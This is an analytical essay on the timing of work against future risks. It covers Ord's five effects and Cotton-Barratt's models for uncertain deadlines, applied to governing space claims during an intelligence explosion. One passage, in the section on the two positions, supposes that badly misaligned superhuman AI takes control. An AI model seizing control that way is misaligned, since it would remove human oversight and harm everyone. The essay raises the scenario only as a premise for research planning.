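# Early or late work on future risks, applied to the challenges after an intelligence explosion

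## The choice between early and late work on a future risk

People who want to reduce a future risk can work on it early, when they know little about it, or late, when they understand it better but have less time left. This choice comes up for any distant danger, but most of the writing on it comes from people who study existential risks, which could kill everyone or permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. Examples include an engineered pandemic with no survivors and a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. In his 2014 paper *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord described the main effects that make the same work more valuable at one time than at another.

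For example, a group might have ten researcher-years, say five people for two years, to study who may claim resources outside the Solar System. Somebody will eventually decide this, perhaps by treaty, perhaps just by letting the first arrivals keep whatever they reach. The group can do its research now or wait until shortly before the decision.

Who may claim resources in space is already a research topic, though a young one. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, count about ten billion galaxies that probes from Earth could reach. They estimate that the minimum energy needed to accelerate ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light is less than the Sun puts out in a minute. If settled star systems are easy to defend, as they think likely, the first claims could stand indefinitely. Existing law offers a starting point, since the Outer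 Space Treaty limits how far states may extend their territory into space, as Haqq-Misra (2023) notes in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes that every probe leaving the Solar System carry a superintelligent AI to enforce property rights in the new colony and stop the colony from launching probes to seize what belongs to others. Even this early proposal leaves much of the work for later, including the final rules, which would be settled in a period of careful reflection. The essay allows that launches might have to wait until then.

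A group that started today would have to guess whether the claimants will be states, companies or AI systems acting for them, and whether a settled star is easy to defend. If it waited, it would know more about both questions, but negotiators might already have settled the text of the treaty.

### What one more year of work is worth

The group can divide the ten years between direct and meta-level work. Direct work is work on the risk itself, such as drafting a rule for claims on another star system. Meta-level work makes later direct work better or more plentiful. For example, the group could train young lawyers in space law, or spend six months finding out whether property claims are the right problem to worry about.

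Whether a group works early or late, what matters is the marginal value of its work, meaning what that work adds to what other people will do. If a hundred lawyers are going to read a draft treaty anyway, one more reader adds only the problems that reader catches and the others miss. Marginal value is usually small because of diminishing returns, where each added unit of work on a problem tends to achieve less than the one before. MacAskill and Moorhouse take two versions of this from the economics of growth. In "fishing out", researchers find the easy results early, so each further step takes more effort. In "stepping on toes", many people work at the same time and get in one another's way or duplicate one another's results.

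Suppose, for illustration, that the first ten researcher-years settle half of what research could ever settle about claims on other star systems, and that every further ten settle half of what remains. If the group puts in ten researcher-years and nobody else works on the question before the decision, the group settles half of what could be settled. If other people put in ninety researcher-years, the group's work raises the share settled from about 99.8% to about 99.9%.

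Going first does not by itself make the group's work valuable, even though the first ten years are the productive ones. If researchers in the other ninety years would have covered the same ground before anyone had to decide, the group has only produced some answers sooner. That is useful only if somebody uses the answers in the meantime, or if having them changes what the later researchers do.

### Why the date matters when the quality does not change

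Two equally careful pieces of research can differ greatly in value because of when they were done. The most obvious reason is that people working earlier have less information. Ord describes people as "nearsighted with respect to time", meaning that the further off a threat is, the less they can tell about its form, its likelihood and what would help. An early study of how mining companies might divide up a nearby planetary system, however thorough, is wasted if no company ever gets there and the real contest is between two governments.

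The amount of other work also depends on the date, though less obviously. The group's ten researcher-years will be a large share of the total if the decision about space comes in three years, because very few people will have worked on it by then, but probably a tiny share if it comes in fifty. EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a topic page on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, makes the general point that only people alive and working now can act on near-term risks, while others can deal with later ones. The group does not know when the decision will come, but its work counts for more if it comes soon, which is a reason to prepare for an early decision even if a late one is more likely.

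Research also takes time to have an effect, because someone has to read it, believe it, and carry it into a negotiation or a law. A better proposal that arrives a month before a treaty is signed may do less than a rougher one that diplomats have had for five years. Some advocates of early work on space rely partly on this argument. *Space governance*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that merely delaying risky moves in space could need more agreement between countries than anyone can get. It describes deciding in advance how to allocate property and settle disputes over it as an especially promising alternative.

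Waiting gives a group more information but leaves less time for its results to be used, and a small change in the estimates can reverse which option is better. Suppose a group that works now has a 20% chance of picking the version of the question that will matter, and a group that waits has an 80% chance. Suppose also that early results have a 90% chance of reaching the people who decide in time, and late results a 40% chance. Early work then has an 18% chance of being both relevant and in time, and late work a 32% chance, so waiting looks better. If the late results' chance of arriving in time is halved, their combined chance drops to 16%, and starting now is slightly better. These figures are invented, and real groups would struggle to estimate any of them to within a factor of two. The calculation also leaves out how much work other people will do, which is central to the recent argument.

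### When the later workers may be AI systems

For most of history, people who came to a problem later knew more than their predecessors, but their numbers were limited. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, doubling roughly every eighteen years. A group that waited five years could expect better information and a slightly larger research community.

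AI could change that. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI roughly as capable as people across cognitive tasks, such as a single system that could do the work of a lawyer, a programmer and a biologist about as well as they do, though definitions vary. An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast AI progress in which AI systems do most of the research that improves AI. They might design a better model in weeks, and that model might then design the next one even faster. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes years of progress compressed into months or less. According to the paper, only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and automating that work could add the equivalent of millions more.

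Whether this will happen is in dispute. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves give only about even odds that AI systems improving AI software would make progress accelerate, and the futurist Ramez Naam is sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). The early stages are visible, though. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to AP (2026), it found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. A doubling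 in a year is also much slower than compressing years of progress into months, and it concerns research on AI, which may tell us little about how well AI systems would handle space law.

An intelligence explosion would raise several problems. The most familiar is alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The others are the post-explosion challenges, such as whether digital minds (AI systems that may have experiences or interests) should have rights, and how to stop a small group from using AI to seize a state. MacAskill and Moorhouse list many such challenges, including claims on space resources. At the usual pace of technological progress, people might not need to settle those claims for centuries. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think that once AI can do research, technology will more likely than not advance by a century in a decade. The decision could then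 come within the careers of people now at university.

For these problems, far more people or AI systems could be available to do the work later. MacAskill and Moorhouse base their estimate of this growth on two trends. The cost of running a model at a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these let the industry run about 25 times as many AI workers of the same ability each year. If AI systems do as much work on claims in space in one year as ten human researchers would, and the topic's share of AI effort stays the same, they will do the work of 250 researchers the next year and 6,250 the year after. Ten researcher-years of work would then take them about two weeks in the second year and about fourteen hours in the third.

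In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, growth is fivefold a year, which delays the two-week mark by only a year. A more serious concern is that the labour might not go to this question at all. Companies might use nearly all of it to build better AI, or the systems might be much better at code than at designing institutions. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest speed-ups in fields that advance by reasoning rather than by slow experiments, and working out a fair rule for claiming stars is nearly all reasoning.

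The group could also save its researchers' salaries and buy AI labour later, instead of having the researchers do the work then. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss this idea for charitable donors in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026).

But the same speed that makes more workers available later also gives them less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. AI systems might finish the research on space claims in an afternoon, while governments would still need months or years to reach an agreement. "Shortly before the decision" could then mean a few weeks in which the people deciding also have many other emergencies to deal with.

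### The two positions

The case for deferral, which critics and defenders both tend to call "punting", rests on two scenarios. If AI far beyond human ability arrives and is badly misaligned, it takes control, and nobody will ever use the group's research on property in space. If it is aligned, AI researchers can do the same research far better than the group could, in a tiny fraction of the time and with knowledge of the actual circumstances. In both scenarios, the group's ten years of work achieve almost nothing, and the group would have done better to spend them on alignment or another problem that people must solve before such help exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse state a version of this argument in order to answer it, and they accept it for some problems.

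The case for early work is that some decisions will come before AI systems can give good advice on them, and some options will be gone by then even if the decision itself comes late. For example, rival governments might agree to share what lies beyond the Solar System while neither knows who will get there first. Once one of them has a clear lead, it has much less reason to sign, and better advice will not change that. The agreement has to be ready beforehand, so people have to do the research while they are still few and badly informed. The millions of AI researchers would arrive too late to help with it.

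## 2014: Toby Ord's five effects of timing

Ord published his essay in July 2014 through the Global Priorities Project, a group that studied how to choose among ways of doing good. He thought that much of the existential risk humanity faces lay decades or more ahead, quite plausibly more of it in the 22nd century than in the 21st. He advised spending more of the next decade on meta-level work and leaving most research on specific risks for later decades. He based this advice on five effects, of which nearsightedness favours late work, while course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth favour an early start.

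### How a decade of work can go to waste

Ord illustrates the harm of nearsightedness by imagining a woman who believes that AI is the largest existential risk and spends ten years looking for ways to make self-improving AI safer. She might later learn that another risk was more urgent, that she had picked an unimportant part of AI risk, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that she should have worked on policy to regulate AI research. In each case, her decade of work loses some of its value. Nobody could blame her for not being omniscient, but she did leave herself "unnecessarily at the mercy of bad luck", because if she had done her ten years of work later, she would have had a better idea of what mattered most.

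Work that others would have done anyway is a slightly different problem from the rest, because it can target the risk perfectly and still add nothing. To avoid it, a researcher would have to foresee what others will do as well as what the risk will look like. Ord later adds another disadvantage of working early, which is that people may go on to build tools that make the same research much easier.

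The group with ten researcher-years to spend on claims in space runs all of these risks. It could write a good legal code for settlers and then find that the contest was over the Sun's energy and never reached other stars, or that a foreign ministry's lawyers had independently drafted much the same code.

### Four reasons to start early

Nearsightedness alone would mean that everyone should wait, but a change of course is worth more the earlier it comes, because more of the effort still lies ahead. In Ord's example, the effective altruism movement is building up specialists in one particular risk when it would do better with people who could work on any risk, and each year that nobody notices the mistake adds more of those specialists.

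As a rough example, suppose the space group expects other people to put ninety researcher-years into questions that have a 10% chance of being the ones that matter. The group uses one researcher-year to find questions with a 20% chance, and everyone switches to them. The gain is equivalent to nine researcher-years of work on the questions that matter. If the group does this only after half of the ninety years have gone by, the gain is four and a half. Most of the difficulty is in getting everyone to switch, which Ord counts as part of the work.

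People too nearsighted to choose a research question may also be too nearsighted to choose a course. The essay doesn't address this worry directly, but the example about specialists suggests an answer. To prefer flexible people over specialists, people in a movement only need to know that they can't tell which risk will matter. The worry still applies to a course that depends on details, such as moving the whole field from treaties to technical defences for settled stars.

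Self-improvement is also best done early, because its benefits build up over the time that remains. Ord's standard example is a university degree, and he also includes better time management and political influence, if the gain lasts and needs little upkeep. Organisations can improve themselves too, by becoming more efficient or, more importantly in his view, by lowering the risk that they collapse or cut off their own potential to grow. Suppose four years of full-time training make a researcher 20% more productive. If the decision is thirty years away, she gives up four years of work and gains the equivalent of 5.2 over the remaining 26. If it is twenty years away, she gains only 3.2, so the training is not worth it.

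Growth means using labour or money now to have more of it later. Money in a bank or the stock market might earn a few per cent a year after inflation, and Ord reckons it would buy twice as much labour in two or three decades. Fundraising can grow faster for a few years, until the easy donors run out. Movement building, where each recruit may recruit others, can grow at double-digit percentages, and he thinks an early hour spent on it "could very well produce a hundred extra hours" later. Turning one hour into a hundred requires average growth of about 20% a year over 25 years, or about 14% over 35. That leaves little room for the plateau he expects once the movement has reached most of the people who are easy to persuade.

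If the plateau comes soon, growth is still worth having, but delaying it does much less harm. Ord describes an organisation that raises $10,000 a year before some improvement and $1,000,000 a year after it, and suggests treating such a case as self-improvement if the organisation will spend most of its time at the higher level. Suppose it makes the jump thirty years before the money is needed. It then raises an extra $29.7 million in total, and waiting a year costs it $990,000, or about 3% of that. By comparison, a movement growing at 20% a year right up to the deadline would lose a sixth of its final size by starting a year late.

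Serial depth is the effect Ord is least sure of. Some research may have to be done in sequence, with each result depending on the one before, just as builders have to put up one storey of a skyscraper before they can start on the next. Saving all the researchers for the final year would then fail, since most of them would have nothing useful to do. But Ord doesn't know how many years ahead such research has to start. The examples he had seen in the business literature ran to a couple of years at most.

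*A note about differential technological development*, a later essay on LessWrong, uses a toy model in which the chain is far longer. Aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, so 180 people would finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that can be worked on at the same time, but each takes 25 years however many people join in. If AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it completes all 900 of the parallel person-years, because it leaves too little time for the four slow pieces. The 25-year figure is an assumption, but the essay gives a reason why theoretical work might be so slow. It may take a new generation of researchers, raised on a half-finished framework, to see the problem in a new way. On this view, a couple of years would be a good guess for engineering but far too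 short for inventing a field's basic concepts.

A large supply of AI researchers would not remove the problem. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, so more of them could usefully work at once. But there would still be a limit on how many could do so, and hardly anyone has studied how fast that limit could rise.

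### Resources that can wait for their purpose

Some early work is mostly unaffected by nearsightedness because nobody has to decide yet what it will be used for. Ord's examples are building political influence, advocates for the cause, money and earning potential. If the space group saves its salaries for twenty years, it can hire lawyers, engineers or negotiators depending on what the treaty needs by then, whereas writing a legal code now commits it to a guess about what will be needed.

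Some general-purpose resources are more flexible than others, though. Money is about as flexible as a resource can be. A trained space lawyer can move to other kinds of treaty but probably not to pandemic research, and influence with one government is worth little if another turns out to control the launches. Flexible resources also need somebody to keep them and remember what they were for. Unlike a published paper, which stays in the library, a movement can break up or lose interest.

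### Two factors of ten

Ord finds it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He finds it equally plausible that labour spent now on growth, or on pointing people in a better direction, could produce ten times as much value. He made these judgements without data on how much past research on distant problems turned out to be useful, or on the returns to recruiting. He ends the essay by asking for quantitative models.

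Several moderate doubts are enough to produce a figure as low as a tenth. If the woman working on AI had a 56% chance of escaping each of the four ways of wasting her decade, and these chances were independent, she would have a 10% chance of escaping them all. If each chance were 80%, her overall chance would be 41%. So people who disagree only mildly about each doubt can reach overall estimates that differ by a factor of four, and nobody can measure any of the four chances well.

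The tenfold gain is harder to trace, and it doesn't obviously match the hundred hours that one hour of movement building might produce. A plateau could explain the difference, as could nine out of ten of the extra hours going to something useless, but the essay doesn't connect the two figures. 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety* (2026) gives a later estimate. It credits BlueDot Impact, a seven-person organisation that runs courses, with the equivalent of nearly a hundred careers, assuming the courses made each person who went into the field about 10% more likely to do so.

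The space group can use the two factors as they stand. One unit is the value of one researcher-year of direct work done shortly before the decision. If the group spends its ten years on direct work now, it gets one unit, compared with ten if it does the same work late and a hundred if it spends the ten years on growth or course setting now. These figures assume that "ten times as much value" means ten times the value of late research, which seems to be what Ord means. If he meant ten times the value of early research, growth or course setting would yield ten units, the same as waiting to do direct work.

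The break-even point follows from this. Let *r* be the relevance of early direct work, meaning the value of one early year as a fraction of one late year. Let *g* be the number of late researcher-years that one year of early meta-level work brings in if it succeeds, and *s* the chance that it succeeds. It fails if, for example, the movement falls apart first or the recruits go and do something else. Early direct work then beats early meta-level work when

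*r* > *s* × *g*

If meta-level work is certain to succeed and has a gain of ten, direct work is better only if *r* exceeds 10, meaning that an early year is worth more than ten late ones. Nearsightedness can only lower *r* from 1, so even people with perfect foresight would do better to recruit. If *r* is a tenth and the gain is still ten, direct and meta-level work are equally valuable when meta-level work has a 1% chance of success.

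This calculation assumes that the hundredth late researcher-year is worth as much as the first. Suppose instead that returns diminish as steeply as in the earlier example, where every ten researcher-years settle half of what is left. Ten late researcher-years then settle 50% and a hundred settle 99.9%, so ten times the labour achieves only about twice as much. The table gives the break-even relevance under both assumptions.

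| Late researcher-years gained per year of meta-level work | Chance of success | Break-even relevance if every year counts equally | Break-even relevance with steep diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | none (above 100%) | none (above 100%) |
| 10 | 20% | none (above 100%) | 40% |
| 10 | 5% | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| 2 | 10% | 20% | 15% |

The answer depends much more on whether growth works than on how nearsighted people are. Raising *r* from a tenth to a half, a large improvement in foresight, changes the decision only if meta-level work is unlikely to succeed or would gain little. The gain also differs from person to person. A reader who replied to Ord in 2014 pointed out that an outstanding AI researcher should probably do AI research, and a gifted evangelist should recruit. Someone ten times better at research than at persuading people may have an *r* above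 her own *s* × *g*, whatever the average.

Nearsightedness matters more when choosing between researching now and researching later. The break-even relevance is then 100% minus the chance that the late work never happens or comes too late to be used.

### When early research pays anyway

Ord allows several exceptions. A field may need some specialist research early on for course setting, to find out whether a risk is credible or which part of it to focus on. Early research can also make a subject respectable enough for mainstream academics to take up, which could bring in vastly more labour than any recruiting drive. And it helps with fundraising and with keeping a movement going, since people drift away from a cause that stays abstract for years. The reader who mentioned evangelists put this last point more bluntly, saying that those who only talk about doing research "attract people who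 like to talk about research". The same reader thought that concrete research teaches things that planning cannot.

Ord replies that the overall picture stays the same in each of these cases, because the research is worth doing for its effects on course setting, self-improvement or growth. This defends the rule partly by definition, since almost any early study teaches somebody something and might attract somebody to the field. Almost any researcher could therefore claim the exemption.

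Even with these exceptions, the rule still affects how much early research a group does and which questions it picks. Suppose each year of the space group's recruiting brings in two late researcher-years while the group has nothing to show, and ten once it has spent a year on a serious study. Ten years of recruiting alone would then yield 20 late researcher-years. One year of study and nine of recruiting would yield about 90, and a second year of study would reduce the total to about 80. The exceptions therefore justify the first year of research, but the rule still favors recruiting for the other nine.

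The group would also choose different research topics. It might study whether a settled star system can defend itself before working on a treaty with two hundred articles, because the answer to the first question would change what everyone else works on. If it were doing research for its own sake, it might well do the reverse.

The exceptions would leave the rule with little use in a field so new that nobody could steer it or recruit for it without first doing several years of research. The study of claims on other star systems may be close to that, since a recruiter with no findings has little to offer a good young lawyer except the topic itself.

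Ord also warns that a movement that grows too fast may fill up with noise, change its core values or become more likely to collapse. Collapse is the easiest of these risks to quantify. Growth of 20% a year makes a movement about 6.2 times larger after ten years, and growth of 30% makes it 13.8 times larger. If the slower movement has a 10% chance of collapse, the faster one will still be larger on average unless its own chance of collapse exceeds about 60%. A change of values is worse in that it's easy to miss, since a movement can double its membership while turning to other problems.

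In January 2026, an EA Forum moderator revived Ord's essay and asked whether the past decade's effort had gone to the right things. One reader commented that the movement should have put more into growth and less into research, but admitted that this meant questioning "a pretty marked success".

### The horizon behind the advice

Ord's advice on AI depended on when advanced AI would arrive, which he estimated from a survey that Müller and Bostrom (2016) later published in full in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they asked 549 people in what year the chance of a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" would reach given levels, and 170 replied. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040 among all respondents and 2050 among the 29 who replied from the hundred most-cited authors in AI. Ord concluded from these dates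 that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away.

The sample leaned towards people with a special interest in the question, since 72 of the 170 respondents had attended two AGI conferences in Oxford that Müller and Bostrom state they had organised or hosted. More important for timing, Ord used the midpoint of the respondents' estimates and left out the spread, which ran from a 10% chance of such a machine by 2022 to a 90% chance by 2075. One reader quickly asked whether 25 to 35 years was really a long time, and noted that early researchers would do a larger share of the safety work if AI came sooner. Researchers addressed that point with formal models in 2015.

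By late 2026 forecasters disagreed more than ever about when advanced AI would arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median forecast in large surveys of AI researchers moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. In spring 2026 the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave a median year of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, which is 24 years off and close to what Ord assumed. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI systems that could replace all of an AI company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that both superforecasters and AI experts had underestimated progress over the previous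 eighteen months, which is a reason to distrust the later dates. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five.

Both factors of ten would be smaller over a shorter horizon. If they apply to a decision thirty years away and build up at a steady rate, early direct work loses about 7% of its relevance for each year before the decision that it is done, and labour put into growth gains about 8% a year.

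| Years until the decision | Relevance of early direct work | Late researcher-years per year of growth work | Chance of success at which the two are level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 10 | 1% |
| 20 | 22% | 4.6 | 5% |
| 10 | 46% | 2.2 | 22% |
| 5 | 68% | 1.5 | 46% |
| 3 | 79% | 1.3 | 63% |

Over thirty years, growth beats direct work even if it almost always fails, but over three years it has to succeed nearly two times in three to match direct work. Real movements don't grow at a steady 8%, though. A young movement that grew by half each year would multiply 7.6-fold in five years, and growth would then need only a 9% chance of success to match direct work over that period. A short horizon therefore rules out only the slow kinds of growth, such as money in the stock market.

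Self-improvement loses value in the same way. With five years left, a four-year degree is worthwhile only if it makes the graduate at least five times as productive. The value of course setting depends on how much effort is still to come, which may not shrink as the time left does. If AI systems do most of the research in the final year, a good change of course just before that year could still redirect nearly all of it. Serial depth matters for research that must be done in long stages, which first becomes urgent as the horizon shrinks and then impossible. In the toy model with 25-year pieces, a group with ten years left gains nothing by starting them.

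The table also assumes that events a few years away are easy to foresee, which might not be true during an intelligence explosion. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that AI could fit a century of technological progress into a decade, a treaty signed three years into such a period would have to deal with technology that would otherwise have been thirty years away. Early direct work would then again have a relevance of 10%, while a movement would still have only three years to grow, enough for a gain of 1.3. Building a movement would not do much better than saving the ten researcher-years until the last moment, and early direct work would do far worse, provided that the last moment is long enough for anyone to use them.

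## 2015: Two models for work with an uncertain deadline

Ord's advice on AI assumed that most of the risk lay 25 to 35 years away. A year later, in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked what changes if nobody knows the date. He concluded that, other things being equal, people should start direct work sooner and favour risks that might come early.

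He argues that if AI comes within a few years, hardly anyone will be able to help except the people already at work. A researcher-year aimed at an early date is therefore a large share of a small total, as with the space group's ten years. With diminishing returns it achieves more, and nobody can make up afterwards for work left undone. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, reports on a follow-up project whose summary makes the same point, that long-term problems can be left until more people are available, but near-term work has to be done now or not at all.

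Cotton-Barratt's other, simpler reason to discount distant payoffs is that a catastrophe or other surprise may ruin long preparations. If the chance of that were 1% a year, preparations for a date thirty years away would lose about a quarter of their expected value. That loss is small next to Ord's factors of ten, so the case for early work depends mostly on how much other people will do.

### AI soon and AI later

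Cotton-Barratt divides the possibilities into two scenarios. In S ("soon"), people first have to deal with roughly human-level AI within 20 years of 2015. In L ("later"), this happens 20 to 70 years after 2015. He leaves out longer timelines because work done in 2015 probably matters less in them. The 20-year cut-off is a guess at where the best strategies diverge, and readers can move it without changing the rest of the analysis.

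Ord's advice still suits L, since persuading people to take up careers in AI safety may take decades to produce results. S requires direct work, for example on how to give a machine the right values. With so little time, researchers might also have to bet on one kind of AI and solve the problem only for that kind. A reader of *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, the post announcing the paper, asked what such work would look like. Cotton-Barratt suggested studying the likeliest designs for advanced AI, finding ways to contain it, and collecting good data on human values in case machines could easily learn those values. He added that all of this could turn out to be useless.

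Ord treated nearsightedness as a reason to wait until the risk was closer, but here it favours early work. A group can't wait for a better view of an AI that arrives in five years, so it has to choose between aiming at a near scenario and aiming at a distant one, and it sees the near one better. In Kumar's article, Cotton-Barratt argues that this clearer view gives people more influence over the near scenarios. To show how work aimed at a distant scenario can be wasted, the article gives the example of a researcher who spends years making deep neural networks safe, only for human-level AI to use an entirely different design.

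But people in 2015 did not foresee even the next decade very clearly. In his 2026 essay on timelines, Ord points out that nine years earlier there were no large language models or transformers, the network design they rely on. A researcher in 2015 who studied the designs that seemed most likely would have missed the one that mattered most. Work on containment depends less on the design and would probably have stayed more useful.

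### Why a unit of work is worth one over the total

Both models need a rule for how fast returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt takes one from the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, which covers problems that need solving only once and whose difficulty people can't guess even to within a factor of ten. Its examples include building an economical fusion reactor and settling the Goldbach conjecture, an old question about prime numbers.

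The post assumes that each problem is solved once the total work on it reaches some threshold, and that the work achieves nothing until then. Nobody knows where the threshold is. As a rough test of this uncertainty, the chance that the threshold lies between X and 10X should be at most 30% for any amount of work X.

Suppose the threshold for some problem lies between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, and each tenfold step in that range is equally likely to contain it. There are four such steps, so each has a 25% chance. Going from 10 researcher-years to 100 then adds as much to the chance of success as going from 10,000 to 100,000. If *a* is the bottom of the range, *b* the top, and *x* the total work, then

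chance of success = ln(*x*/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The gain from one more unit is the slope of this curve:

gain from one more unit = 1 / (*x* × ln(*b*/*a*))

Here ln(*b*/*a*) is about 9.2. Whatever the range, the gain from an extra researcher-year is inversely proportional to the existing total. A researcher-year added to a total of 100 raises the chance of success by about 0.11 percentage points, and one added to a total of 1,000 raises it by about 0.011 percentage points.

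The relevant total is all the work anyone will have done by the deadline, including later work. An extra year of work changes the outcome only if the total would fall short of the threshold without it and reach the threshold with it, whether that year comes first or last. Cotton-Barratt stresses this comparison in another post in the series, on valuing research by what would have happened without it. In a further post, Cotton-Barratt turns from single problems to whole areas, such as a research field or a campaign for several related policies. Claims in space are one such area, since a treaty has to settle many questions.

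### The direct-value model

The first model compares the direct value of a little extra work on each scenario, assuming this work doesn't change anyone else's efforts. X stands for either S or L.

- *p*(X) is the probability that people will face X.
- *m*(X) is the chance that one more unit of work on X solves it.
- *v*(X) is the expected value of that unit, equal to *p*(X) × *m*(X).
- *n*(X) is the relevance of a unit of work done now, allowing for nearsightedness.
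- *r*(X) is the total relevant work that people will do on X before they need the solution, if X is what happens.

The letter *r* stood for relevance in the comparison of Ord's two factors, but here it is an amount of work. Logarithmic returns make *m*(X) proportional to *n*(X)/*r*(X), so

*v*(S)/*v*(L) = [*p*(S)/*p*(L)] × [*n*(S)/*n*(L)] × [*r*(L)/*r*(S)]

The last fraction is upside down compared with the others because more total work makes each unit worth less. Cotton-Barratt leaves out a term for the range of each problem's possible difficulty. He argues that it rarely matters much, because even if one problem's difficulty could span six orders of magnitude and the other's only three, the term would change the result by at most a factor of two.

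He asked colleagues at the institute to estimate the three ratios. Their median for *p*(S)/*p*(L) was 0.22, which means that if AI came within the seventy years, it had about an 18% chance of coming soon. They estimated that work on S was 1.5 times as relevant as work on L, and that L would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying the ratios gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so a unit of work on S was worth about three times as much as a unit of work on L, even though L was about four and a half times as likely.

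When the total *r* is uncertain, the right figure to average is 1/*r*, and a small chance of neglect has a large effect on the result. Suppose L has an equal chance of receiving 100 or 10,000 researcher-years. The average total is 5,050, but one more researcher-year is worth as much as if the total were certain to be 198. Someone who expects the later problem to get "lots of work" could therefore badly undervalue work on it if there is a real chance that interest fades.

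### The growth model

Cotton-Barratt calls the assumption that today's work has no effect on how much others do later "particularly questionable". His other model goes to the opposite extreme, with work on each problem growing exponentially until the deadline because of the attention and work the problem has already received.

Suppose people have done 100 researcher-years on a problem so far, and someone adds one. The total is now 1% higher than it would have been, and it stays 1% higher. If it would have reached 10,000 by the deadline, it reaches 10,100, so one year of work has brought in a hundred. Under logarithmic returns, a 1% increase is worth the same at any total, so the date of the deadline drops out of the calculation. All that matters is how large one unit is compared with *h*(X), the work people have done on X up to now:

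*v*(S)/*v*(L) = [*p*(S)/*p*(L)] × [*h*(L)/*h*(S)]

The median estimate was that L had received three times as much past work as S, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. On these numbers, work on the later scenario is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the soon one. The formula omits nearsightedness, presumably because most of the work that today's unit brings in will happen much closer to the event.

The two results differ by a factor of five, mostly because of growth. If L has had three times as much work as S so far but will have had ten times as much by its deadline, then a unit put into L has about 3.3 times as much growth ahead of it as a unit put into S. The remaining factor of 1.5 comes from the missing nearsightedness term.

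Cotton-Barratt chose the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that work on the later scenario is useful mainly for the attention and further work it attracts, and that people should design it accordingly. Ord's preference for meta-level work therefore still holds, but only for the scenario where there is enough time for that work to have an effect.

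### What a few estimates can support

The estimates varied widely. The bottom two rows of this table show the product of all the lowest estimates, the product of all the medians, and the product of all the highest estimates.

| | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*(S)/*p*(L), eight estimates | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| *n*(S)/*n*(L), five estimates | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| *r*(L)/*r*(S), five estimates | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
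| *h*(L)/*h*(S), five estimates | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Value of soon work relative to later work, direct-value model | 0.12 | 3.3 | 153 |
| Value of soon work relative to later work, growth model | 0.17 | 0.66 | 17 |

In the direct-value model, soon work could be worth anything from an eighth as much as later work to 153 times as much. These extremes exaggerate the disagreement, because they combine all the lowest or all the highest estimates, and nobody may have held either combination. The five estimates of relevance and the five of total work can be paired in 25 ways. Soon work is worth more than later work in 19 of these pairings with the median probability, 17 with the lowest, and all 25 with the highest.

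Five of the six exceptions at the median probability involve the one researcher who expected L to receive only 1.4 times as much work as S. So the direction of the result depends mostly on whether L will attract many more people than S, which a sceptic could reasonably doubt. In the growth model, soon work is ahead under only two of the five estimates of past work.

These numbers are useful for answering someone who dismisses the soon scenario because it is unlikely, but a funder can't use them to decide how to divide a budget. With the other medians held fixed, soon work is worth more in the direct-value model if the chance of AI coming soon is above about 6%, and in the growth model if it is above 25% (both conditional on AI coming within the seventy years). Cotton-Barratt concluded that the two kinds of work are of similar value, with neither ahead by several orders of magnitude, so a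 very good opportunity in one is often better than a typical opportunity in the other. The figure of 153 is slightly at odds with that conclusion. He also thought the models "weakly suggest" doing more work on AI coming soon.

As a check, he asked whether people would neglect such work if nobody corrected them. People tend to like problems that are close and concrete, which would favour this work, but they also hate to look silly. If AI has a 1% chance of coming soon, then in the other 99% of cases people will look back and think the chance was obviously close to zero, and a researcher who spent twenty years preparing for it will seem to have wasted that time. He thought the fear of looking silly was probably the stronger influence.

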